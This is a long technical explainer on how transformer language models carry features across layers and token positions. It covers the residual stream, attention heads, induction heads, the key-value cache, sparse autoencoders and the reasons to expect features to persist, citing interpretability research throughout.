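# How transformers carry information across token positions and layers, and which features persist

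## The residual stream, and the two ways information can persist

A transformer is a type of neural network, and nearly all current large language models are transformers or close relatives. These models take in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and output the probability that each token in their vocabulary comes next. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program turns these predictions into text by sampling one token, appending it to the context and running the model again. The program repeats this loop many times to produce a long answer.

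The model computes with vectors, which are lists of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. An embedding matrix supplies a starting vector for each token. That vector then passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3), each with two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them and processes each vector separately. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on neural network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) associate MLPs with transforming features and retrieving facts. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

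Each token position in a sequence, numbered from left to right, has its own vector, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream. A text of 100 tokens therefore has 100 residual streams. Information can persist in these vectors in two ways that are easy to confuse. Something present at one layer may still be there some layers later, and something present at one token position may also be present at later positions.

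### How a layer updates the residual stream

Write $x_{l,t}$ for the residual stream at position $t$ as it enters layer $l$. The layer computes an attention output $a$ and an MLP output $m$, and adds both:

$$a_{l,t} = \mathrm{Attn}_l\big(\mathrm{Norm}(x_{l,1}), \dots, \mathrm{Norm}(x_{l,t})\big)$$

$$m_{l,t} = \mathrm{MLP}_l\big(\mathrm{Norm}(x_{l,t} + a_{l,t})\big)$$

$$x_{l+1,t} = x_{l,t} + a_{l,t} + m_{l,t}$$

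The $x_{l,t}$ term in the last line is the residual connection, which carries the old vector forward unchanged. The sum $a_{l,t} + m_{l,t}$, which is added to it, is the layer contribution. Some models, including PaLM, feed $x_{l,t}$ to the MLP without adding $a_{l,t}$ first, which changes the value of $m_{l,t}$, but the three terms are still added the same way. A sublayer is said to "read" from the residual stream when it multiplies the vector by its input matrices, and to "write" to it when it adds its output back.

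A normalization step comes before each read, an arrangement called pre-layer normalization, or pre-norm. Early transformers normalized the output of each sublayer instead. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that modern models consistently normalize first. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Llama 2 uses RMSNorm, a simpler version that omits the subtraction.

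The model normalizes only the copy that the sublayer reads, so the vector on the residual connection keeps its full size. Suppose a layer writes a vector of length 10 into a stream of length 50. That vector makes up roughly a fifth of the next layer's input. If later writes bring the stream to length 200, the vector is still there in full, but it makes up only a twentieth of what a layer reads.

Substituting the update into itself, one layer after another, gives the unrolled form:

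$$x_{l,t} = x_{0,t} + \sum_{k=0}^{l-1} \left( a_{k,t} + m_{k,t} \right)$$

The residual stream at any depth is the token's embedding plus everything that attention and MLPs have written at that position so far. After 50 layers, this sum has 101 terms, or more if one splits attention into its heads, the parallel units whose outputs add up to $a$. Because the unembedding is a linear map, every head and every MLP adds its own direct contribution to the score of each candidate token, if the final normalization is treated as a fixed rescaling.

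### The grid of layers and positions

The two indices of $x_{l,t}$ suggest a drawing, with layers going up and token positions going to the right. Here it is for a two-layer model and the text "Michael Jordan plays":

```
l = 2     x(2,1)        x(2,2)        x(2,3)  -->  next token
            ↑       ↗     ↑       ↗     ↑
l = 1     x(1,1)        x(1,2)        x(1,3)
            ↑       ↗     ↑       ↗     ↑
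l = 0     x(0,1)        x(0,2)        x(0,3)

          Michael       Jordan        plays
          t = 1         t = 2         t = 3

↑   residual connection, plus what the layer adds in its own column
↗   attention (there are also arrows from t = 1 straight to t = 3)
```

The residual connection carries information up through the layers at one token position, and the MLP also works within a single position. Only attention moves information between positions. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, give a simplified example of how the two directions work together. An attention head copies a *Michael* feature from position 1 to position 2. MLPs at position 2 combine it with *Jordan* and add an associated feature, *plays basketball*. A second head copies that feature to position 3, where the model predicts "basketball". For Llama 3 70B, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 separate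 attention links into position 101 (8 heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 earlier positions), and each link carries a signal of 128 numbers.

In a standard transformer, only attention can move information between token positions. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a quantitative version of this, with the proof checked in Lean, a proof language. To first order, meaning for small changes, the influence of position $s$ on a head's output at a later position $t$ contains the attention weight from $t$ to $s$ as a factor, and it is zero if no chain of attention steps leads from $s$ to $t$. Large changes can behave differently, and the paper constructs a head that puts almost no weight on a token even though a large change to that token would flip the output. Its measurements on the model Qwen3-8B suggest that most routes between positions are short, since a median of 71% of the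 effect of removing a piece of the prompt travelled by a single attention step. Hybrid models are an exception to the attention-only rule because they replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which pass a running state from token to token.

Zhang (2026) notes in *Residual Stream Duality in Modern Transformer Architectures* that transformers mix information across token positions in a way that depends on the content, but usually just add it across layers. Some newer designs change how layers are combined. DenseFormer, for instance, inserts a weighted average over earlier layers after each block, so the simple unrolled sum above doesn't describe it.

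Every arrow in the drawing points up, or up and to the right. A vector that first appears at the input to layer 20 at position 5 can therefore affect position 9 only from layer 20 onward. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *information flow in transformers*, compares this to a computer program in which a stored value is visible to some later operations and not to others. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a head must sometimes compute something that is also computed at an earlier position, because the result appears there only at a higher layer. During generation, the sampled token carries information back down to the bottom of the next column, but that information is only the token's identity.

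The labels under the columns can also be misleading. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) stresses that in the middle layers each residual stream is a mixture of several input tokens. For example, the column above "plays" soon contains a good deal of information about Michael Jordan.

### Carry-over across layers and persistence across tokens

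Carry-over across layers means that a feature written at one layer is still present at later layers of the same token position. In the grid, this is a comparison up one column. Persistence across tokens means that a feature present at one token position is still elevated at later positions, measured at the same layer. This is a comparison along one row.

Carry-over happens by default because the residual connection passes everything up to the next layer. Persistence across tokens has no such default, because no connection runs directly from $x_{l,t}$ to $x_{l,t+1}$. If a feature is elevated at ten consecutive positions at layer 12, the model must have written it at each of them. Attention may have copied it from an earlier position, or the lower layers may have computed it anew at each position from the nearby text.

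A feature can persist across tokens without carrying over through the layers, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose layer 3 writes a feature for "this text is in French" at every position, and layer 6 subtracts it everywhere. Measured at the input to layer 5, the feature persists through the whole document, but it never reaches layer 7. Or suppose a contract mentions a closing date once, and the model writes a feature for the date at that token and leaves it there. That feature carries over through every later layer but does not persist across tokens. Later positions can still fetch it through attention when the date matters, so a feature can remain available without persisting.

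### What a feature is, and how researchers get at one

A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as its language or the person under discussion. Researchers usually model it as a direction $d$ in the residual stream, with the projection $d \cdot x$ as its strength. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its strong form treats the whole vector as approximately a weighted sum of such directions. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, because no single direction captures some well-documented representations. Under the superposition hypothesis, models represent many more features than the vector has dimensions. The directions then cannot all be at right angles to each other, so a projection onto one of them picks up a little of the others. A weak projection at a later layer or position may therefore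 come from interference by other features.

Three tools come up again and again in this field. The simplest is the linear probe, a linear classifier (often a logistic regression) trained to predict a property from activation vectors. For a yes-or-no property it computes

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot x + b)$$

and learns $w$ and $b$ from labelled examples. A probe that does well on new text shows that the information is there in a form a linear rule can extract. Whether the model makes any use of it is a separate matter.

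Steering tests whether a direction in the residual stream influences the model's output. The experimenter adds the direction $v$ while the model runs, replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha v$, and observes how the output changes as the strength $\alpha$ varies.

Probes and steering both need a property that someone has picked in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features without that. It is a small network with an encoder and a decoder:

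$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{in}}\, x + b_{\mathrm{in}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{out}}\, z$$

The encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $z$ of feature activations, usually several times as long as $x$. ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the columns of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ (many implementations add a constant offset as well). The column that belongs to a feature is its decoder direction, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training minimizes

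$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second, the sum of the activations, pushes most of them to zero. Designers typically fix the decoder columns at length one. Otherwise the network could cheat by shrinking every activation and lengthening the columns to match, which lowers the penalty without making anything sparser.

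The penalty also reduces activations when a feature is clearly present, which matters when measuring the feature's strength. Top-k SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest activations. An ordinary SAE of either kind processes one vector at a time, the residual stream at one layer and one position. It receives no separate input from earlier positions, so nothing in its equations favours features that stay active from token to token.

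### The communication channel, and Hewitt's objection

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard picture of the residual stream. It describes the stream as a channel through which all layers communicate and which does no processing itself. Because reading from and writing to the stream both involve linear maps, the output matrix of an early component can be multiplied by the input matrix of a later one. The product, called virtual weights, describes how much the later component picks up of what the earlier one wrote, however many layers lie between them.

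Components need not interfere with each other. An attention head works in a small subspace of the stream, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can use separate subspaces. Elhage and colleagues write that "once added, information persists in a subspace unless another layer actively deletes it."

They also expected the residual stream to be crowded, because an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the layers below contain 100 neurons for every dimension available to carry their output. They saw hints that some neurons and heads free up space by writing the negative of what they read. Their detailed analysis covered only toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. *Talking Heads* later found the predicted kind of channel in two language models, where earlier layers write features into low-rank subspaces that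 later layers read.

Elhage and colleagues call the structure of the residual stream "deeply linear". In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt disputes the usefulness of this description and asks what the stream is linear with respect to. The stream is a sum of sublayer outputs, each with weight one. But a network with no residual connections is also a linear combination of its sublayer outputs, with weight one on the latest and zero on the rest, and nobody would call such a network linear in any useful sense.

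His main argument concerns steering. If we add a vector $v$ to the stream at layer $q$, every sublayer after $q$ receives a different input. The outputs of these sublayers change through normalization and the nonlinear function in the MLP, and attention also draws differently on other positions. All the later terms in the sum therefore change in ways we cannot predict from the sum alone, so the stream at a later layer is neither its old value plus $v$ nor its old value plus a simple function of $v$.

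One part of Hewitt's argument does not apply to pre-norm models. He writes the MLP with a normalization after its output matrix, and concludes that what the MLP adds to the residual stream is not even linear in the neurons' activations. A pre-norm block adds the output matrix's result directly to the residual stream, so the addition is linear in the activations. His argument about steering still holds, because the block still normalizes the MLP's input and applies a nonlinear function.

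The two sides disagree less than their wording suggests. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot linearize through MLP layers, and Hewitt grants that additive interventions often work, perhaps because residual connections make it easier to learn functions that allow them. But he rejects the inference that the architecture itself justifies steering or probing, so the evidence that either method works has to come from its results.

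The same caution applies to carry-over. Projecting the update onto a feature's direction $d$ gives an exact account of its strength between layer $l$ and a later layer $l'$:

$$d \cdot x_{l',t} = d \cdot x_{l,t} + \sum_{k=l}^{l'-1} d \cdot \left( a_{k,t} + m_{k,t} \right)$$

If a feature has strength 4 on entering layer 10, and layers 10, 11 and 12 contribute +1, −3 and 0, it has strength 2 on entering layer 13. The original write is still fully included in the sum, but the feature is half as strong. The size and sign of the later contributions depend on the trained weights and the text, and may depend on the feature itself, so researchers have to measure them.

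## How attention moves a feature to later tokens

Only the attention outputs $a_{k,t}$ in that sum can bring in information from earlier positions. Each combines the outputs of many heads, so we start with a single head.

### One attention head, step by step

Take a head in layer $l$ at position $t$. Write $\bar{x}_s$ for the normalized copy of the residual stream at position $s$ as it enters the layer. The head multiplies the copy at its own position by one matrix to get a query. It multiplies the copy at every position up to and including $t$ by two other matrices to get a key and a value:

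$$q_t = W_Q\,\bar{x}_t, \qquad k_s = W_K\,\bar{x}_s, \qquad v_s = W_V\,\bar{x}_s$$

The dot product of the query with a key gives that position a score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query vector. Finally, the head adds up the values in proportion to the weights and multiplies the total by an output matrix:

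$$h_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, v_s = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, \bar{x}_s$$

Elhage and colleagues stress that a head's queries and keys determine which positions it reads, while its OV map, the product $W_O W_V$, separately determines what it copies from them. Two later positions that put the same weight on the same token therefore receive the same vector from it. In one-layer models, this causes odd mistakes. For example, a head that makes "in mind" and "at bay" more likely after an earlier "keep" must also make "in bay" and "at mind" more likely.

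Now suppose a feature with direction $d$ has strength 4 in the normalized copy at token 5, and the OV map returns 0.8 of that direction. If the head at token 20 puts a weight of 0.5 on token 5, it adds

$$4 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 1.6$$

to the feature's strength at token 20. If it instead spreads its weight evenly over ten tokens, token 5 gets a weight of 0.1 and only 0.32 arrives.

That second figure assumes the other nine tokens lack the feature. If all ten have it at strength 4, the later token receives the full 3.2. A head that spreads its attention widely therefore computes something like an average. It passes on what many tokens share, such as the language of the document, and dilutes what only one of them has, such as a name.

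The 0.8 depends on the head's weights. It could be zero, or it could be negative, in which case the head writes the feature's direction with the opposite sign. The OV map can also turn one direction into another. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to look for heads that mostly copy, since a positive eigenvalue means the map returns some combination of tokens with the same sign. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. In somewhat larger models, they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model predict pronouns and verb forms.

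A head can give a token a large attention weight and still move little information from it. The weights must sum to one even when no earlier token is useful, and many heads then put most of their weight on the first token of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Its value vector is small, so the head adds almost nothing.

### Many heads and many layers

The heads in a layer work independently, and their outputs add up. If two heads each add 1.6 of a feature and a third adds −1, the feature gains 2.2. The next layer's heads read streams that already contain these additions, so they can move the same information again. In our example, a head in a later layer with the same attention weight and OV map could read the 1.6 at token 20 and add 0.64 at token 30 (ignoring normalization).

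Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, because it behaves like one head with its own attention pattern and its own OV map. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers. Elhage and colleagues found that these pairs contributed little in their two-layer model, but speculated that larger models might rely on them more. A head's output can also change a later head's queries or keys, and so change which positions the later head reads from, even if the later head copies none of that output.

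On average, attention falls off quickly with distance. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, averaged the weights over all heads and layers of several small models. Between distances of 5 and 80 tokens, the mean weight fell by 92% in GPT-2, 90% in Llama 3.2-1B and 82% in OPT-1.3B, mostly within the first 40 to 50 tokens. At 80 tokens, the mean weight was between 0.001 and 0.002. A weight that small would deliver less than 0.01 in our example.

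But this average does not show whether any single head puts most of its weight on one distant token. The same study tested whether models could pick out a made-up name from earlier text over three distractor names. How quickly a model's average attention fell did not predict its performance on this test.

### Induction heads

The standard example of heads working together across layers is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If A was followed by B earlier, and A appears again, the head makes B more likely. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", with "cat" at positions 2 and 9 and "sat" at position 3. The model can predict "sat" in three steps:

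1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at position 3 attends to position 2. It writes a vector meaning "the token before this one is *cat*" into the stream at position 3.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at position 9 forms its query from "cat". The key at position 3 now includes the vector from step 1, so the two match and position 3 gets a high weight.
3. The induction head's OV map copies the identity of the token at position 3 to position 9, which raises the score of "sat" as the next token.

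The second head's query matches keys that encode the preceding token, so the head attends to "sat" and not to the earlier "cat". Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the first head's output enters the second head's keys. They found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes a second route, Q-composition. A head at position 9 attends to the earlier "cat" and copies its position. The induction head then uses that position in its query to attend to the token right after that "cat".

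Neither route requires features related to "sat" to be more active than usual at positions 4 to 8. The information stays at position 3 until a later token's query matches the key there, as with the closing date in the contract example.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared, and raises that token's score. Because the sequence is random, the model can't just be using common word pairs.

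"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared during a short period early in training, at the same time as the induction heads. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the paper's evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is correlational.

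Later work suggests that in-context copying depends on MLPs as well as attention heads, even in small models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found heads with strong induction behaviour in all eight small open models it examined, with scores from 0.87 to 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Removing the single strongest head significantly reduced in-context copying in only three of them, possibly because other heads can do the same job. Removing the MLP in the same layer reduced copying at least as much. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head.

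Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, describe concept-level induction heads, which attend to the last token of a multi-token word and copy the whole word. These heads work in parallel with token-level induction heads, which copy single tokens. When the researchers removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word.

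### How many hops fit into one pass

A head in layer $l$ reads $x_{l,s}$, which does not include layer $l$'s output at position $s$. Later positions can therefore read that output only in layer $l+1$ or above.

Each hop from one position to another uses one layer, so a model with $L$ layers allows at most $L$ hops in a row. The limit is 12 for the smallest GPT-2 and 80 for Llama 3 70B. An induction head needs two layers, one for the previous-token head and one for itself.

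The limit applies to the number of hops, not their length. One head can move a feature from the first token to the ten-thousandth in a single hop. But a feature that moved only through previous-token heads would advance one token per layer, so in the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, it could move at most 12 tokens.

The limit matters most for chains of lookups in which each step needs the result of the last. Suppose a text says that the key is in Anna's bag, that Anna's bag is in Ben's car and that Ben's car is in Leeds. To work out where the key is, the model may have to look up which bag holds it before it can look up the car, and any MLP processing in between also takes up layers. Most routes are probably far below the limit, since Xu and colleagues found that most of the effect of a piece of the prompt typically travelled through a single attention step.

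Even a single hop can happen too late to be of much use. If layer 70 of an 80-layer model is the first to write some result, later positions can read it only in layers 71 to 79, which leaves few layers to use it. Later positions can't read the final layer's output at all, so it can affect the rest of the text only through the sampled token.

Sampling feeds the word predicted by the upper layers back into the model at layer 0. If an upper layer at "plays" predicts that the next word is "basketball", and the program appends that word to the text, its embedding enters the next column at layer 0, where even the lowest attention layer can read it. A model that writes out an intermediate result can therefore use all its layers to process it, though only the word itself returns to layer 0.

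### What the key-value cache keeps

Attention carries information only from earlier to later positions, so adding a token to the end of a text does not change the columns before it. Programs that run language models therefore store the keys and values from every layer and every earlier position in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. For each new token, the model computes one new column. At each layer it compares the new query with the stored keys, takes a weighted sum of the stored values, and adds the new token's own key and value to the cache.

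When a user submits a prompt, the program can fill the cache for all the prompt's tokens in parallel, which is called pre-filling. Beckmann and Butlin point out that keys and values are usable only by the model that produced them. If a conversation switches to a different model, the new model has to build its own cache from the transcript. The same model on another server will rebuild almost exactly the same cache.

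In Llama 3 70B, the cache stores about 164,000 numbers for each token's keys and values, by Beckmann and Butlin's figures. It does not store the residual streams or the queries. Later tokens can therefore use a feature from an earlier position only if some head's key or value matrix carries it into the cache.

The entries also never change. If a text mentions a "bank" at token 50 but only makes clear at token 200 that it means a river bank, the model can't update the entries for token 50 and has to write the correct meaning into the streams from token 200 on.

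### Where context collects

Any later position can read information directly from the token where it first appeared, but there is evidence that models also collect context at punctuation marks and function words such as "the" and "of". Training can encourage this, because errors at later tokens send gradients back to the positions those tokens read. Zhang, Lin and Li (2025) propose in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens* that function tokens activate the most predictive features from the context.

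In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the preceding text they could recover from a single token. They combined the token's hidden states from all layers into one vector and trained a copy of the model to rebuild the earlier text from it. Across models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, this worked best for determiners and punctuation and worst for nouns. This may be because a noun's own meaning takes up more of its residual stream than a comma's does.

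As with a linear probe, this does not show that the model uses the information. Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted such tokens from test questions, which lowered accuracy. On BABILong, a test of reasoning over long texts, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 38.8% to 35.9% without punctuation and to 30.7% without punctuation and common function words. But deleting words also changes what a text says and makes it unlike the training data, so I think these drops alone are weak evidence that the model uses the information.

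A better test leaves the text unchanged and restricts which earlier tokens later positions can attend to. *SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each token could attend only to the first three tokens, the 256 nearest tokens, and all earlier separators (punctuation marks, tabs and line breaks). The table shows the results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The last row drops the distant separators and uses the same amount of memory for a longer stretch of recent text.

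| What each token can read | Share of cache in use | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 77.8 |
| First 3 tokens, nearest 256, all separators | 47% | 77.2 |
| First 3 tokens, nearest 380 | 48% | 70.9 |

So storing the separators helped more than storing a similar number of additional recent tokens. Chen and colleagues also tried keeping tokens at fixed intervals, which worked significantly worse, so having some distant tokens to read does not fully explain the benefit. The differences were smaller on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where the same three set-ups scored 65.7, 64.7 and 63.4.

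Other experiments suggest that this depends heavily on the model. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three models to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules, then set parts of their residual streams to zero. The periods and question marks were necessary and sufficient for good answers in 5 of 12 layers in GPT-2, 1 of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model, and no layers in Gemma. The GPT-2 result is less striking than it sounds, because the question mark came at the end of the prompt, where we would expect the upper layers to assemble the answer anyway.

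Their experiment with the first period is more informative. They replaced the residual stream at that period with the one from a different prompt, then asked about the other prompt's facts. In the DeepSeek model, the answers followed the other prompt about 20% of the time at most layers, but about 60% of the time at layer 4. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4. At around the same depth, replacing the sentence itself stopped having much effect, which suggests the sentence's content had moved to its period by then. However, Gemma again showed almost no response.

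Dangal and Shakya found mixed results too. They replaced function tokens before a target word and compared the damage with that from replacing the same number of content words. In OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions did more harm than replacing content words at 16 of 21 distances, but in Llama 3.2-1B it never did. Replacing punctuation almost never did more harm in any of the three models tested. However, they replaced punctuation with line breaks, which Chen and colleagues count as separators, so the line breaks may have served as collecting points instead.

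Dangal and Shakya also changed the attention scores directly. This raised the attention function tokens received by 16–24% but did not improve retrieval in GPT-2 or Llama 3.2-1B. They conclude that function tokens contribute through the contents of their hidden states, not through how much attention they receive.

### How much one position can hold

A period token can collect only as much context as its residual stream can hold. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much information a single position carries. They ran 262,144 texts through Llama 3.2-1B and recorded the hidden states at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024.

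A binary autoencoder, which is similar to an SAE except that every feature is either on or off, was trained for each layer and position. The training discourages features from switching on and off together. Adding up each feature's entropy then gives an estimate, in bits, of how much the hidden states vary from text to text. Since the tokens up to a position fully determine its hidden state, this also estimates how much information the state contains about those tokens.

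The entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off. Deeper layers reached higher values and levelled off later, as one would expect if each layer adds context to the output of the layers below. Intrinsic dimension, a geometric measure of how many independent ways the states vary, also grows with context. All the entropy estimates stayed below 700 bits, in a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions.

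Cho and colleagues interpret the plateau as a sign that each layer has a fixed bandwidth. Once a layer reaches that limit, they argue, the model must discard or distort some of the information from earlier tokens. They have no evidence that the model loses information from the oldest tokens first, and new information may overwrite only part of the information from an old token.

I think the plateau reflects how much information the model uses rather than how much the vector could hold. In principle, 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each can store 32,768 bits. The estimate also depends on the autoencoder, which may miss faint features. The estimate was accurate on artificial data with known entropies of up to 512 bits, but it can't be checked the same way on real hidden states, whose true entropy is unknown. The curve could also flatten because distant text adds little that helps predict the next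 token.

A second experiment supports this reading. Cho and colleagues gave the model film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative, preceded by up to eight solved examples. Adding examples made the prompt longer but lowered the entropy at the final token. They suggest that the examples help the model remove information irrelevant to the task. Entropy would not drop if the final token only accumulated information from earlier ones, so the amount of information at a position also depends on what the model has to do there.

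In either case, a single residual stream seems to carry only a limited selection of a long text. The model as a whole can hold more, because each new token adds its own stream and its own entries in the cache. A text of 1,024 tokens leaves 1,024 sets of keys and values to read from. But if each stream has limited room, a feature that stays elevated for hundreds of tokens uses some of that room at every token. Leaving the feature in the cache uses that room only at positions where an attention head retrieves it.

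## Why features are expected to persist

Keeping a feature elevated at every token uses capacity, so we need a reason to expect models to do it. There are three arguments, based on the architecture, how language changes over the course of a text, and what training rewards.

### Old terms stay in the sum

The unrolled sum keeps every vector that a component writes, so a feature should last until another component writes a vector that cancels it. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) found that individual entries of the residual stream show strong continuity from layer to layer. This is weak support for persistence, because any running sum changes gradually when each new term is small relative to the total, and a feature could still fade over ten layers.

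The argument covers carry-over across layers only, not persistence across tokens. Even across layers, a feature's share of the normalized input shrinks as the stream gets longer. If a layer adds an update $u$ to a stream $x$, the squared length becomes

$$\lVert x + u \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 + 2\,x \cdot u + \lVert u \rVert^2$$

Adding an update $u$ to the stream $x$ shortens it only if $x \cdot u$ is below $-\lVert u \rVert^2 / 2$, so an update at right angles to the stream always lengthens it. In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) argue that in a space with so many dimensions, successive updates are unlikely to oppose the stream consistently enough to stop it growing.

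In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the stream's length grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold in total. A vector written at layer 5 that no later layer adds to or opposes therefore falls to about a fifth of its original share of the stream. In some of EleutherAI's models, however, the stream gets shorter over part of the network.

Whether this growth weakens the influence of early or late layers depends on how much the later layers write. In GPT-2 XL, the attention and MLP outputs grow at roughly the same rate as the residual stream, so late writes keep their influence while early ones fade. Figliolia and Millidge worry about the opposite case, in which weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages late layers from producing outputs large enough to change the direction of an already large stream. Early features then keep more of their share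 of the stream because later layers add less to dilute them.

Normalization also makes exact deletion difficult. To remove a feature of strength 4, a layer has to write −4, but its normalized input shows the feature's strength only relative to the norm of the residual stream. Writing new information with a larger norm is easier and has a similar effect on what later layers read. However, *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* identifies attention heads and MLPs that delete information used only in early layers.

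### Models without a plain sum

Several recent models have replaced the plain sum, so the argument needs restating for them. One is Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters whose weights were released in July 2026 (*Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). It uses attention residuals, in which each layer takes a weighted average of earlier layers' outputs, with softmax weights that depend on the input. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proposed this method in *Attention Residuals* because fixed weights dilute each layer's contribution as the stream grows. In principle, a feature from layer 5 could be almost absent from layer 20's input and reappear in layer 30's without any component writing it again.

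DeepSeek-V4 keeps several parallel residual streams at each token position. DeepSeek-AI's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the update as

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, F_l(A_l X_l)$$

where $X_l$ has one row per stream and $F_l$ is the layer. $A_l$ sets the mixture of streams that the layer reads, $C_l$ distributes its output over the streams, and $B_l$ mixes the old contents. $B_l$ has no negative entries, and each of its rows and columns sums to one.

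Because the columns of the mixing matrix sum to one, mixing moves a vector between streams but doesn't change its total across them. The architectural argument therefore still holds for the total. But each layer reads only a weighted mixture of the streams, and the weights depend on the text, so a feature with a large total can still be weak in what a particular layer reads.

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) examines how a model with a similarly widened stream used the extra width. One branch preserved early attention outputs across many layers, while the other three stayed local. Layers in all residual networks draw mostly on the outputs of nearby layers, so the paper isolates the effect of the extra width by subtracting the pattern of an otherwise identical model without it. This general reliance on nearby layers is consistent with old terms staying in the sum but counting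 for less.

*Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single residual stream. Findings about persistence in older models may therefore not transfer to designs without a single stream. These designs change only how information moves across layers, which *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) treats separately from position in the sequence.

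### Slow topics and fast syntax

The second argument is based on how quickly properties of the text change. An article about river ecology is usually still about river ecology fifty tokens later, with the same author and style. The part of speech, by contrast, changes at almost every word. If a model represents these properties, we might expect its features to change at the same rates.

This idea has roots in slow feature analysis, a method that Laurenz Wiskott and Terrence Sejnowski introduced in 2002. In a video, the brightness of a single pixel flickers from frame to frame, while the object in view stays the same for seconds. A signal that varies slowly is therefore a good candidate for something meaningful. For data that comes in steps, the method looks for a function $y_t = g(x_t)$ that minimizes the average squared change:

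$$\Delta(y) = \big\langle (y_{t+1} - y_t)^2 \big\rangle$$

The function must have mean zero and variance one, since otherwise a constant would be the slowest function. Each further function must also be uncorrelated with the slower ones already found. Under these constraints, $\Delta = 2(1 - \rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between neighbouring values, so the slowest function has the highest correlation between neighbouring values.

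Suppose a yes-or-no property of text holds at half of all tokens and switches with probability $p$ from each token to the next. Its values $k$ tokens apart have a correlation of $(1 - 2p)^k$. For a topic that switches once in 200 tokens on average, the correlation is 0.99 between neighbouring tokens and still 0.37 between tokens 100 apart. For a syntactic property with $p = 0.3$, it is 0.4 between neighbouring tokens and 0.01 between tokens five apart. $\Delta$ is 0.02 for the topic and 1.2 for the syntactic property.

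The division between slow-changing meaning and fast-changing syntax is only approximate. A quotation or bracketed passage can run for a page, and the model has to track that it is still open until it closes, but the meaning of a particular word may matter for only the next token or two.

### Features that belong to regions of text

nostalgebraist applies similar reasoning to sparse autoencoders. On this view, the features people find interpretable are mostly properties of a region, such as a phrase, a passage or the whole text, and hold equally at every position inside it. If token 500 is in the middle of a long English passage, token 501 cannot be in the middle of a long Chinese one. The residual streams of neighbouring tokens should therefore contain a lot of redundant information, which an ordinary SAE ignores.

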